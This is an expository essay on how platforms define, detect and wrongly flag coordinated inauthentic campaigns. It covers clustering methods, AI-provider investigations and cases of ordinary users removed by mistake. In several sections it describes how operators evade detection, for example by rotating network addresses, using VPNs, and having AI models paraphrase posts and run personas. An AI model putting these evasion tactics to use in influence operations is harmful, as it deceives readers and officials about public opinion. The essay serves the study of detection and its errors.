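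The case for a narrow line on platforms therefore depends on the reasons for these decisions. A resident who works for the bus company risks her job if the platform makes her use her real name, whether or not a law requires the platform to do so.

### One hidden speaker, or a false crowd

Supporters of stricter rules reply that a pseudonym hides one speaker's identity, while 200 sockpuppets mislead readers about how many people agree. Readers of an unsigned leaflet know that its author is anonymous, but a councillor who reads 200 invented complaints might change her vote because of the number alone.

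This distinction is sound, but past anonymous writing doesn't always fit it neatly. McIntyre signed some of her leaflets "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", which suggested a group. In 1795 Alexander Hamilton defended a treaty with Britain as "Camillus" and then defended Camillus against critics as "Philo Camillus". The second name was a sockpuppet, but two essayists could hardly pass for a popular movement. The number of invented voices therefore matters, which makes the line a matter of degree again.

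The platform can avoid choosing a number by defining the offence as using several identities as apparently independent supporters of the same cause. The number of identities would then affect only the penalty. Hamilton would be guilty of a small violation. McIntyre would not, because her signature didn't present readers with several independent supporters. X's ban on boosting the same posts from several accounts comes close to this definition.

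Tulsa is an awkward case for the reply, because the teenagers almost literally faked an audience. Anyone who excuses them but condemns the sockpuppets needs a further reason. One is that the Trump campaign collected the sign-ups, could check them, and chose to publicise the total, whereas people reading 200 posts about bus fares can't check the posts.

The reply also fails to cover the paid posters in version C, since all 200 of them exist.

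### Remedies short of removal

**Sponsor labels.** A label saying that Turning Point Action had paid for a post would have disclosed the sponsor and let the students keep posting. A platform may be slow to act even when it knows of a hidden tie. Facebook said the 14 Pages that promoted the Daily Wire weren't CIB because the accounts were real. It didn't concede that they had broken its branded content rules until months after the press report.

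**Reduced reach.** X can keep posts out of search results, trends and recommendations, push replies lower, or confine a post to its author's profile. It can also ask someone with several accounts to choose one to keep, then suspend the others. Limiting the operator to one account fits the narrow line well, since they can still speak but can no longer pose as many people.

On 21 November 2025 X began showing the country where an account is based. Within days, people found that several accounts that claimed to belong to American women who supported Trump were based in Thailand, according to Axios (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that NewsGuard, a firm that tracks misinformation, had identified popular accounts whose owners claimed to be American but were in Eastern Europe, Asia or Africa. Users consulted the feature more than 360 million times in roughly the first few weeks, according to a count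 quoted in Android Central's *X's new 'transparent' location labels for accounts have people questioning everything* (2025).

Some of the locations were wrong. The American author Hank Green's account appeared to be in Japan. Travel and VPNs, which route a connection through another country, can cause such errors, and Social Media Today reported that X blamed some of them on an older database. A wrong label can make an honest person look like an impostor, though that is less serious than losing the account.

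Correct locations can mislead too. Fortune found no evidence linking the newly exposed accounts to foreign governments, so a reader who sees "Thailand" and concludes that a government is involved may be wrong. To limit the loss of privacy, X lets users show a region instead of a country, according to LexisNexis' *Platform X starts showing which countries its users are based in* (2025). Showing locations would do nothing about the bus-fare campaign if its operator lived in the same city.

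Platforms can also combine exposure with removal. When X took down a set of accounts, including 200 that posted about American AI and energy policy, one supporter welcomed a shift towards exposure and counterspeech. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, replied that Twitter and the Stanford Internet Observatory used to do that.

A platform could require proof that each account belongs to a different person. The Trump campaign's website used a weak form of this check. It sent a PIN to each phone number, but people could get around that with a temporary number. Identity documents are harder to fake, but requiring them intrudes more on users' privacy. From 2007, South Korea made large websites verify the identity of people who posted. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one company, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck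 down the requirement.

A personhood credential could reduce that drawback. An issuer, such as a government office, would check once that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The person's phone could then prove cryptographically to a platform that it holds a valid credential, and send a code unique to that person on that platform. If the person opened a second account, the phone would send the same code, so the platform could detect the duplicate without learning the person's name.

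But the credential's issuer would gain power over who may speak, and people without documents could lose access. A strict limit of one account per person would also end the separate pseudonymous accounts that X allows, although a platform could permit a few. A credential also would not expose paid posters, since each of Turning Point's teenagers could have proved that they were one person.

### The bus-fare posts under a narrow line

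Under a narrow line, the platform leaves the residents and the union members alone, even if 200 members paste the same sentence. At most, it might show fewer copies so that they don't crowd out other posts.

The platform also leaves the paid posters' accounts up. If it learns about the payment, it adds the client's name to their posts, and it can act against the firm if the firm keeps hiding its clients. Some people will think this too lenient, and it does have a drawback. Columbia Journalism Review describes a leaked Facebook document on Stop the Steal, the movement that disputed the 2020 US election result. Staff wrote that the company's emphasis on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection. A platform with a narrow line on deception can still enforce its rules against incitement, but it has to do so separately and in time.

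In version D the platform removes the invented residents and lets the operator keep one account, under a pseudonym if they like. The platform first has to establish that one person runs all 200 accounts. If the evidence is doubtful, it can lock the accounts and ask for further proof, as X does when it detects suspicious activity. A real resident could then provide that proof and keep posting, though she would give up some privacy.

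## Signals that mark a coordinated network

Investigators usually need several shared signals to establish that one person runs 200 accounts. Two accounts on the same network address may belong to neighbours, but chance is a poor explanation if they also joined on the same afternoon, post the same obscure links and go quiet on the same days. Investigators group accounts that share more of these signals than unconnected people plausibly would.

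### Who can see what

Platforms, outside researchers and AI model providers each see part of the evidence. Almost every signal also has an innocent explanation.

| Signal | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same network address | Platform | A university or mobile carrier puts thousands of people behind one address |
| Same device | Platform | A family shares a tablet |
| Accounts registered in a batch | Platform; partly the public, if profiles show a joining date | A union helps members sign up at a meeting |
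| Same payment details for ads | Platform | An agency pays for several clients |
| Matching posting times | Anyone | News breaks and everyone reacts |
| Same links, hashtags or reposts | Anyone | Fans follow the same people |
| Same app used for posting | Platform; on Twitter, formerly anyone | Many offices use one scheduling tool |
| Bulk requests for posts | Model provider | A union officer drafts sample letters |
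| Reused instructions | Model provider | People copy a prompt from a public guide |
| Many websites on one software installation | Provider whose model supplies them; partly anyone who examines the hosting | A web agency runs its customers' sites |

Private platform data is usually the best evidence that accounts have one owner, so operators try to disguise it. Anthropic reports that the system behind about 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia kept changing their network addresses and ran each account for a while before using it for politics. Users working for Iranian state institutions reached Claude through VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but gave themselves away by repeatedly naming their employers in their conversations.

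Private data is little help in detecting the paid posters in version C of the bus-fare campaign, because they post from their own phones, on accounts they may have opened years ago, and the public relations firm pays them through a bank.

Researchers outside the companies work almost entirely with public conduct, so most published methods rely on it too.

### From shared links to a cluster

The standard method comes from Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. It starts from any trace that accounts leave behind, such as a link, an image, a run of hashtags or a posting time. With links, it works like this:

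1. List the links that each account posted.
2. Give each link a weight that falls as more accounts post it.
3. Score every pair of accounts by how similar their weighted lists are.
4. Keep only the highest-scoring pairs.
5. Treat each set of accounts that the remaining pairs connect as a cluster.

The weight in step 2, known as TF-IDF, comes from text search. It is the number of times an account posted the link, multiplied by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the sample and n is the number that posted the link. The score in step 3 is the cosine similarity of the two accounts' lists of weights. It is the sum, over all links, of the product of the two accounts' weights, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The score runs from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical lists.

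Suppose a sample has 1,000 accounts. Accounts 1 and 2 both posted links a, b, c and d, while account 3 posted a, e, f and g. Link a is the city's page about the fare increase, and all 1,000 accounts posted it. Each of the other links appears in the posts of only ten accounts. Using base-10 logarithms, the weight of link a is log(1,000/1,000) = 0, and the weight of every other link is log(1,000/10) = 2.

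| | Accounts 1 and 2 | Accounts 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Everyone posted a (weight 0) | 12 ÷ 12 = 1 | 0 ÷ 12 = 0 |
| 100 accounts posted a (weight 1) | 13 ÷ 13 = 1 | 1 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.08 |

Weighting removes the match between accounts 1 and 3, which only showed that both had read about the fare increase. Accounts 1 and 2 keep their perfect score because they also share three rare links. Step 5 can still group accounts that have little in common. For example, if account 4 closely resembles account 2, it joins the cluster even if it is much less similar to account 1.

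Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 accounts belong to union members who have each posted only the union's text. Treated as a single item, the text has a weight of log(1,000/200), or about 0.7. Any two members score 0.49 ÷ 0.49 = 1. Weighting doesn't lower their score, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator equally.

Two members who had each also posted three rare links of their own would score only 0.49 ÷ 12.49, or about 0.04. The method therefore singles out members who post about little else, and these may be people the union has only just persuaded to speak up.

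A strict threshold doesn't protect the union members either. In one application, Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5 percent of pairs. In a sample of 1,000 accounts, which has 499,500 pairs, that would leave about 2,500. The 200 union members form 19,900 pairs with a perfect score, almost eight times as many as the threshold would keep.

Pacheco and colleagues acknowledged that genuine movements can produce the same patterns, as can website share buttons, which give everyone the same sentence to post.

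### A lobby's template in the Israel-Hamas war

*Israel-Hamas War on X* (Elmas, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a close real counterpart to the union. The study applied the method to about 4.5 million tweets, nearly all posted between 7 October and 15 December 2023, from 1.5 million accounts. It compared whom the accounts reposted and which hashtags, links, words and images they used. Keeping only the top one in 100,000 pairs and dropping groups of fewer than six accounts left 541 accounts in 11 groups.

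In one group, every account had pasted the same sentences about civilians suffering most in war, with a link to a ceasefire petition from the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation in the United States. The organisation was openly promoting the campaign on its website and Twitter account.

This case is somewhat less clear than the union's. Apart from one tweet in Chinese, the accounts had no original tweets in the data, and they reposted heavily. Elmas and colleagues suspect that someone may have used a network of reposting bots, but they couldn't confirm it. Accounts with little history also score highest under this method, and because the data covers only the war, every account seems to have less history than it does. Twitter could have compared the accounts' devices and addresses, which the researchers couldn't see.

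Other groups included people reposting the press office of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community and people asking for satellite internet in Gaza. The largest group mostly reposted accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader.

The researchers then checked whether coordinated groups also spread false claims. They examined the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had reposted and judged 12 of them misleading, all from three groups. Toxic language did not indicate which groups had misleading posts. A group that reposted accounts linked to the Islamist movement Hizb ut-Tahrir had the most toxic language and no misleading posts, while a group of eight accounts that boosted an Indian fact-checking organisation used mild language and had five. These counts are small, and they may have missed some misleading posts because a researcher checked only those that an AI model had flagged.

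Elmas and colleagues concluded that coordination alone is not enough to justify moderation. A cluster found in public data gives a platform reason to look at the accounts' private data. In the Quaker case, it is hard to see how public data could have settled the question.

### Timing and combined signals

An operator can avoid a match on any one trace by varying it. Researchers can compare accounts on several traces instead, but then they have to decide how many must match.

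In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) compared ways of combining traces on two Twitter datasets. When they merged all the traces into one network, they lost much of its structure and with it some coordinated groups. When they kept each trace in its own layer and looked for groups across the layers, they found nearly all the groups that single traces had revealed, and others. The strictest option, which requires accounts to match on every trace, leaves only the most tightly coordinated accounts.

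In the war study, no pair of accounts passed the threshold on more than one trace, so a platform that required two would have flagged no accounts. It would have left the Quaker campaign alone, but it would also have missed the group that spread most of the claims about Al Jazeera.

Timing can distinguish coordinated accounts from accounts that happen to share the same links. Two people who post the same article a month apart probably found it independently, but two who post the same articles twenty seconds apart every day probably didn't. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) includes timing in its score for each pair of accounts. The score adapts a formula that measures how closely scientists collaborate. For each item that both accounts posted, the formula adds 1/(n − 1), where n is the number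 of accounts that posted it. An item that only the two of them posted adds 1, and one that 101 accounts posted adds 0.01. The paper then reduces each item's contribution as the gap between the two posts grows.

Matches add up, so accounts that match often over a long period can also score highly. The researchers kept hashtags, links, mentions and other actions in separate layers, partly so that an operator couldn't hide a pattern in one kind of activity by adding random activity of another kind. They report better detection than earlier methods on datasets that identify the campaign accounts.

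Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) argued in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* that accounts in one campaign may act at quite different times, and they treated synchronised posting as only one signal among several. They focused on another signal, the app an account used to post, which Twitter once showed publicly under each tweet, as in "Twitter for iPhone".

A study of 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021 found that some operators had used apps with names that imitated genuine ones, such as "Twitter for I phone 0". In one Internet Research Agency group, 12 accounts used five little-known apps and did nothing but repost a mix of real newspapers and fake local ones. The hourly activity of four of the apps rose and fell together, which suggests a single controller.

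Shared apps can also make unrelated accounts look coordinated. One family of 33 apps offered web games, and players complained that the games posted and followed accounts on their behalf without telling them. When researchers signed up with a test account, it automatically followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts. Those players would look coordinated in an analysis of follows and likes, although they had only played a game. An ordinary scheduling service also linked the Internet Research Agency to a Venezuelan campaign, though the two were probably unrelated.

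To test whether the signal helps, the researchers scored accounts in 26 campaigns alongside ordinary accounts. An account's score was the largest number of signals that linked it to any one other account more closely than expected by chance. With five signals, the median AUC across the campaigns was 0.56. AUC is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen campaign account above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding apps raised the median to 0.64.

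The gain held for every campaign except the Cuban one, but a score of 0.64 is a poor basis for removing anyone. The score also measures agreement with Twitter's own decisions about which accounts belonged to an operation. Any campaign that Twitter overlooked is missing from the test, and any real person it removed by mistake counts as part of an operation. X has since stopped providing the app data, so outside researchers can no longer use this signal.

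### Matching videos on TikTok

Comparing links and reposts is harder on TikTok, where users often download a video, crop it, add text and upload it again. TikTok also encourages borrowing with tools such as duets, which users make by placing their own video beside someone else's, sometimes to disagree with it.

In *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025) compared accounts separately on music, speech, images, descriptions and hashtags. They looked for close resemblance rather than exact copies in the material that users tend to alter. Their sample was 24,463 videos with German parties' hashtags from the two weeks before the 2024 European Parliament election.

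The layers picked out different groups of accounts, so searching hashtags alone would have missed some. One group had similarly constructed usernames and was active only around the election. That is suspicious, but a party's volunteers might also open accounts with similar names for a campaign, and the researchers describe it only as potential coordination.

Music was the least reliable match. Thousands of unrelated people may pick the same popular song, and TikTok gives the same identification number to videos that use different parts of it. Giving rare items more weight than popular ones should reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with a song popular only among one party's supporters.

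### How trolls behave on Reddit

All these methods look for accounts that resemble one another. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) examines whether an account's own habits can reveal that it belongs to an operation. The study covers 12,064 Reddit users between 2015 and 2018, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency.

For each user, they estimated how likely the person was, in a given situation, to start a thread, comment on one, reply to somebody or wait. They trained a program to recognise the agency's accounts from these habits and compared it with another that read the text of the posts. The best program based on habits had a median macro-F1 score of 94.9 percent, against 91.2 for text. Macro-F1 averages the results for trolls and ordinary users, so a program can't do well by calling everybody ordinary.

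The difference was much larger after only three actions, when a simple count of each user's choices scored 91.4 percent and text scored 74.2. The agency's staff often opened several threads in quick succession at first, while ordinary newcomers tended to start by replying to other people. The agency's accounts were also more likely to post again within a minute (25.2 percent of the time, against 12.8) and to go silent for more than three days (4.4 percent against 1.3).

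Habits still worked well as a signal when the researchers corrupted the data. Replacing a tenth of the recorded actions with random ones lowered the simple count's score by about one point, and the score stayed above 80 percent when half of the actions were replaced.

Schneider and colleagues found that the trolls were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC, early morning on the US East Coast, and interpreted this as an effort to shape the day's discussion. Those hours are mid-afternoon in St. Petersburg, so the pattern may partly reflect office hours. The timing is a useful signal under either explanation, but if it reflects office hours, it would equally fit an ordinary Russian user who argues with Americans in the afternoon.

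Their results come from one agency on one platform, with staff who worked to quotas. Even there, 18 of the 99 accounts behaved much like ordinary users. A program trained on the agency's behaviour might not detect a small marketing firm or a political party's volunteers.

### Seventy news sites, three minutes

Anthropic investigated LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency that ran about 70 news websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, under the names of journalists who didn't exist. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the articles.

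Several kinds of signal connected them:

- **Registration:** The agency registered the sites' domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. Most of the commenting accounts dated from June and July of that year.
- **Hosting:** All the sites ran behind a single deployment, or software installation, which Anthropic traced to one Claude account.
- **Requests:** Every prompt demanded the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links per article.
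- **Timing:** On 11 September 2025, sites in the network published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

Each signal can mislead on its own. Many businesses register several domains in one summer, web agencies host their customers together, and real newspapers publish the same wire story within minutes. Rogers and Righetti, working only with shared links, couldn't distinguish a Czech operation from media groups promoting their own stories. Anthropic could, because the requests and the deployment showed that one customer was writing for supposedly unrelated newsrooms. The false bylines made an innocent explanation even less plausible.

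This evidence identified the agency, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who its clients were. It thought some of the material might serve clients with a stake in the Congolese conflict, but found no sign that a government was directing the work.

Reused instructions helped link accounts in other cases. The operator in Bangladesh kept switching Claude accounts, but the program behind the fake news requested the same batch each time: 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. The users in the case involving the Iranian exile movement MEK shared no account infrastructure and showed no visible signs of coordinating, but Anthropic connected them through a shared AI agent platform and common working methods.

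### Accounts that look harmless one at a time

A provider can't compare millions of conversations by hand, and much of what an operator asks for breaks no rule. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic searches conversations for patterns. One of the company's models summarises each conversation. The tool then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar meanings end up close together, and groups the similar ones. A model titles each group. Running the tool on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

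In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on a single topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but they formed a large, odd-looking cluster. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them to abuse the service, and removed them. Accounts in another cluster used an identical, complicated prompt for sexual role-play with Claude. Some of the abusers varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but the clustering tool still grouped them because it compares meaning.

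Similar requests don't prove that a single operator sent them, since thirty students with the same essay question would also form a cluster. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts because they appear in a cluster, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that doing so would ban innocent users. Anthropic's clustering tool also can't determine a user's intentions, and it excludes customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic from retaining their data.

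How investigators respond to a cluster depends on the rules in force. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic's staff used Clio to examine conversations about American politics. Most of the election-related activity they removed was general campaigning, such as producing campaign material. Anthropic banned that at the time but now allows it if nobody is deceived, so investigators might take no action on the same clusters today.

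Finding patterns this way means processing the conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic uses the tool for research, it discards small clusters and removes private details. It skips those steps for safety investigations, because a few authorised staff need to trace a cluster to its accounts.

Even the research version may not fully protect users' privacy. In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot that lets outside researchers use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, and said testers had failed to identify any user. According to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), the test did not cover outsiders who could plant conversations designed to draw other people's private information into the published summaries.

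### What AI-written text changes

An AI model can word the same complaint 200 ways, which weakens any method that looks for copied sentences or a shared vocabulary. It also removes the foreign phrasing and recycled jokes that used to expose troll farms. *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour* (Giglietto, Graham and Righetti, 2026) lists generative AI and short video among the changes that complicate detection. Campaigns no longer need to copy and paste, though many still do, including several groups in the war study.

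Signals that come from a campaign's purpose are more durable. An operator who wants visitors for a website has to link to it, and one who wants to make a politician look popular has to follow the politician's account or like or repost its posts. Pacheco and colleagues conjectured that hashtags would also survive paraphrasing, because accounts pushing a topic need to use the same ones.

The bus-fare campaign has no such purpose. Its 200 posts can make a councillor think residents are angry without a link, hashtag or repost. If an AI model wrote them and the operator spread them over a week, the standard method would probably not detect the campaign.

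A platform could find all 200 posts by comparing their meanings, as Anthropic does with conversations. It would find the posts from version A's 200 real residents just as easily, since they are complaining about the same fifty cents. The method therefore treats everyone who agrees with a paraphrased campaign as a possible member of it.

Schneider and colleagues say that conduct is harder to disguise than wording, and their results support that for the years they studied. But the agency's accounts seldom replied to anyone, possibly because conversation takes time and the staff had quotas to meet. Software can now carry on those conversations, as the personas that Claude ran on X and Facebook showed, and an operator could schedule such accounts to post during American hours. A detection program trained on the activity of employees from 2016 may therefore learn habits that AI-run accounts don't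 have.

An operator who uses AI still needs accounts, which somebody has to register, connect to the internet and sometimes pay for. A model provider may also have a record of the requests, unless the operator runs a downloaded model. In that case, if the posts contain nothing worth matching, the evidence is mainly devices, addresses, registration dates and payments, most of which only the platform can see.

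## Ordinary users mistaken for campaigns

A platform that can see devices, addresses and payments will still mistake some ordinary people for operators. Operators run such a small share of accounts that even rare mistakes can outnumber correct findings.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, and 100,000 of them belong to influence operations. Its detector catches 90 percent of those, or 90,000 accounts. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 99.9 million, it flags 999,000 ordinary accounts, and only about 8 percent of all its flags are correct. If it wrongly flags 0.01 percent instead, it flags 9,990 ordinary accounts, and about 90 percent of its flags are correct.

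The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (r × p) ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

If a detector catches 90 percent of the accounts that belong to operations, and one in 1,000 accounts belongs to an operation, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when the detector wrongly flags fewer than about 0.09 percent of ordinary accounts, or one in 1,110.

A stricter detector usually misses more operators, and a platform can't be sure how many operators it has. Both affect the result:

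| Accounts in operations | Share caught | Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% | 999,000 (1%) | 8% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 9,990 (0.01%) | 90% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 9,990 (0.01%) | 83% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 9,999 (0.01%) | 47% |

Staff can correct many of these mistakes by checking the flags. If they cleared 95 percent of the 999,000 ordinary accounts and kept all 90,000 correct flags, about 64 percent of the remaining flags would be right. But they would have to check more than a million accounts, and would still wrongly remove about 50,000.

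The formula also treats each account separately, but platforms remove whole clusters. The 9,990 accounts removed by mistake could belong to unconnected people, or to members of about fifty unions that each lose 200 accounts on the same day.

All these numbers are invented. No platform publishes the rate at which its searches for influence operations flag ordinary people.

### Accuracy scores and borrowed labels

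A detector's published accuracy score depends on which accounts researchers test. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared 1,140 coordinated bots with 1,140 genuine human accounts. Individual bots could look normal, but they tended to change what they posted more than people did. Equal numbers are useful for studying this difference, but platforms don't have equal numbers of bots and people. On that sample, the hypothetical detector with the 1 percent error rate would flag 1,026 bots and about 11 people, so 99 percent of its flags would be right. Among 100 million accounts, 8 percent of the same detector's flags were right.

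The Reddit sample that Schneider and colleagues used was more realistic, but trolls were still about eight times as common in it as operators are on the invented platform.

The choice of ordinary users for comparison also matters. It is easier to tell a sockpuppet from someone who posts about football than from a union member who made the same complaint in the same week. Yet researchers often compare campaign accounts with people who have little in common with them. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have been successful at detecting coordination, but have had only limited success in separating authentic coordination from inauthentic, or harmless from harmful.

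Researchers also usually rely on the platforms to identify which accounts belong to an operation, so they count a detector as correct when it repeats a platform's mistake.

In April 2018, Reddit published a list of 944 accounts that it suspected of links to the Internet Research Agency, and at least four were listed by mistake. About a week later, it had taken those four off the list and unbanned them, according to Global Voices' *In the Fight Against Pro-Kremlin Bots, Tech Companies Are Suspending Regular Users* (2018). Three belonged to one person in the Siberian city of Omsk and the fourth to an American, both of whom had protested publicly. The error rate is unknown, because accounts whose innocent owners never complained would still be on the list.

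### The errors of a bot detector

Researchers have more closely studied the errors of Botometer, a public tool that estimated whether a Twitter account was automated. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested how well it worked over time. They collected its scores for 4,134 accounts in two languages, using three sets of verified bots and two sets of verified humans. They concluded that most studies using the tool would unknowingly count many people as bots and many bots as people.

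An error like this can suggest a bot problem where there is none. If 10,000 residents discuss the bus fare and a detector wrongly labels 5 percent of them as automated, a researcher will report 500 bots. A journalist may then write that bots are stirring up anger about the fare.

Later critics have been harsher. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* concluded that research claiming to measure the number or influence of bots with Botometer had instead measured false positives and other by-products of the method. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025) found biases, hyped results and misconceptions throughout the field. Both papers support the 2020 warning, but neither gives an error rate for the detectors platforms use now.

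The results also don't transfer directly to influence operations, because a bot may only post the weather and a person may run a sockpuppet by hand. Platforms have private data that Botometer lacked, so their detectors may make far fewer mistakes, but outsiders can't run the same test on those detectors.

### The counter-protest in Washington

In July 2018, Facebook removed a protest event created by the "Resisters" page. This was a different kind of mistake, because Facebook was probably right about the page itself.

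The event, "No Unite the Right 2 – DC", was for a protest from 10 to 12 August. Facebook said about 2,600 users had marked themselves as interested. Mark Lance of the group Shut It Down D.C. told the Pennsylvania public radio station WPSU (2018) that activists had been planning protests since June, when white supremacists announced their rally. The early planning took place offline, among people who already knew one another. DCist (2018) reported that his group acknowledged Resisters had created the event, but said local organisers had filled it with their own messages, graphics and videos.

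EFF (2018), an American digital rights organisation, objected that Facebook hadn't given these organisers a chance to show that the protest was theirs or to dispute the alleged Russian connection. The organisers reportedly came from 18 local groups. Techdirt's *Facebook's Censorship Of Legit Activists* (2018) quotes Caleb-Michael Files, a co-host, as saying the removal had "delegitimized our whole event".

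Facebook had reason to act quickly because it couldn't tell who was running Resisters, and whoever controlled the event could have sent hundreds of protesters to the wrong place. But it could have removed the hidden administrators and put one of the five genuine co-hosts in charge. Instead, activists had to create a new event page, and Facebook began contacting the people who had signed up for the old one.

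The protest was one of about 30 events that the network had created since May 2017. The largest drew interest from about 4,700 accounts, and more than 290,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's pages. Facebook didn't say how many of the other events real groups had adopted.

### A mistake copied between companies

In October 2017, Twitter had already suspended the account of Robert Delaware, the American on Reddit's list, and included it in evidence it gave Congress about Russian interference. The House Intelligence Committee then published a list of 2,754 suspended accounts. Twitter first said it was confident in its methodology, but it reactivated the account after press coverage, according to Vice's *Twitter Re-Activated an Account*. Twitter told Delaware that it had labelled his account as spam by mistake. It wouldn't say whether the list contained other errors or whether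 it would ask Congress to correct the list.

Delaware was unlikely to be a Russian agent, since he had warned Twitter's security team in September 2014 about a hoax that the press later linked to the Internet Research Agency. The hoax, spread under the hashtag #ColumbianChemicals, described an explosion at a chemical plant. Delaware lived in the country of Georgia and had posted a few tweets in Russian. Global Voices suggested that his location and his use of the hashtag might have triggered Twitter's systems, although he had used it to report the hoax.

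The owner in Omsk had posted on Reddit about a video game and growing roses. They sometimes used a VPN and had three accounts, one of which they opened immediately after closing another. None of the network addresses the owner shared with Global Voices matched those it had on file for the agency. Global Voices' records were incomplete, but Reddit restored all three accounts.

In May 2018 Twitter restricted nearly all of the 106 accounts whose usernames matched names on Reddit's list. These included the accounts of Delaware and the Omsk user, whom Reddit had already cleared, and of an apparently real marketer in Brazil with no obvious ties to Russia. Twitter did not restrict some matching accounts that looked fake. Global Voices, which couldn't see Twitter's reasons, inferred that Twitter had used the first version of Reddit's list and done little checking of its own.

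Companies have good reason to share such information. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan user who was disguising a planned campaign as grassroots comment. But Anthropic then examined the user's own requests. A company that copies another's list without checking it will repeat any mistakes in it, and may not hear about later corrections.

### The Hamilton 68 list

A wrong label can also harm people who keep their accounts. From August 2017 to December 2018, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, ran Hamilton 68, a public dashboard of the hashtags, topics and links popular among 600 Twitter accounts "linked to Russian influence efforts online".

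The group kept the list secret, partly so the accounts wouldn't change their behavior and partly to avoid wrongly naming anyone. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's paper *The Methodology of the Hamilton 68 Dashboard* said the list was at least 98 percent accurate, meaning at most 12 accounts might not be relevant.

The list deliberately included sincere pro-Russian users and people who had picked up Russian themes from others, perhaps without realising it, so an "accurate" entry didn't have to be an account that Russia controlled. An American who often shared articles from the Russian broadcaster RT could count as a correct entry. The list could therefore have been 98 percent accurate, as claimed, and still have consisted mostly of ordinary people, but many news reports described the accounts as Russian bots.

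Twitter's staff reconstructed the list from the dashboard's requests for data. Only 36 of its 644 accounts had registered in Russia, according to the Daily Dot. That count may understate Russian control, since operators can hide their location. But Twitter's staff, who could see more than where the accounts were registered, concluded that they were "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots".

Twitter Files' *MOVE OVER, JAYSON BLAIR* (2023), part of a series based on company documents, made these internal comments public that January. It called the dashboard a scam and said that, apart from a few RT accounts, the list consisted mostly of ordinary Americans, Canadians and Britons. The series is a hostile source, and material may be missing because, by its own account, a third party ran the document searches.

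The Alliance for Securing Democracy replied in its *Fact Sheet Hamilton 68 Dashboard* that it had repeatedly told reporters some of the accounts belonged to real users and many weren't in Russia. It said it had selected accounts by algorithm and hadn't individually verified them all. But its original methodology had mentioned a manual review of the final list.

The group also defended one of its most disputed findings, about #ReleaseTheMemo, a hashtag supporting the publication of a Republican memo on the Russia investigation. Data Twitter later released contained more than 5,000 mentions of the hashtag by accounts Twitter had tied to foreign operations. But the group's analysis at the time had put the Russian-linked share of the hashtag's use at "a very, very small percentage".

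"Scam" is too strong for a project that published its criteria and warned against misreading them. But anyone who used the dashboard to claim that Russia was behind a hashtag went beyond what the method could show. Yoel Roth, who worked on trust and safety at Twitter, wanted to tell the group that Twitter would publish the list if the group did not. He wrote that real people had been "unilaterally labeled Russian stooges without evidence or recourse". Colleagues were wary of confronting the group publicly, and people on the list learned about it only years later. The group replaced the dashboard with one that tracks only openly attributable accounts.

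### Tunisia's disabled accounts

On 29 May 2020, Facebook users in Tunisia found their accounts disabled, with a message saying they weren't eligible to use Facebook and that the decision was final. Tunisian organisations compiled a list of more than 60 such accounts, according to Access Now's *Transparency required*. Some belonged to journalists, activists and an artist, but many to private individuals with few followers.

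Facebook restored 28 of them after a local partner organisation and Access Now intervened. The company told The Guardian that a technical error had removed a small number of profiles, which it had since restored. But Meshkal's *Facebook Deactivates Accounts of Bloggers, Journalists, Artists* found that while some people got their accounts back quickly because someone with contacts at Facebook had helped them, many without such help remained blocked.

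A week after the accounts disappeared, Facebook announced the removal of more than 900 accounts, pages and groups connected to UReputation, a Tunisian communications firm. Researchers at the Atlantic Council had found that the firm ran covert campaigns around elections in Tunisia and other African countries. Access Now suspected that Facebook had disabled the ordinary accounts by mistake during this takedown, but Facebook never confirmed a connection. The timing and Facebook's use of automated systems to find fake accounts both fit that explanation, but an unrelated fault could also have disabled 60 accounts in one country.

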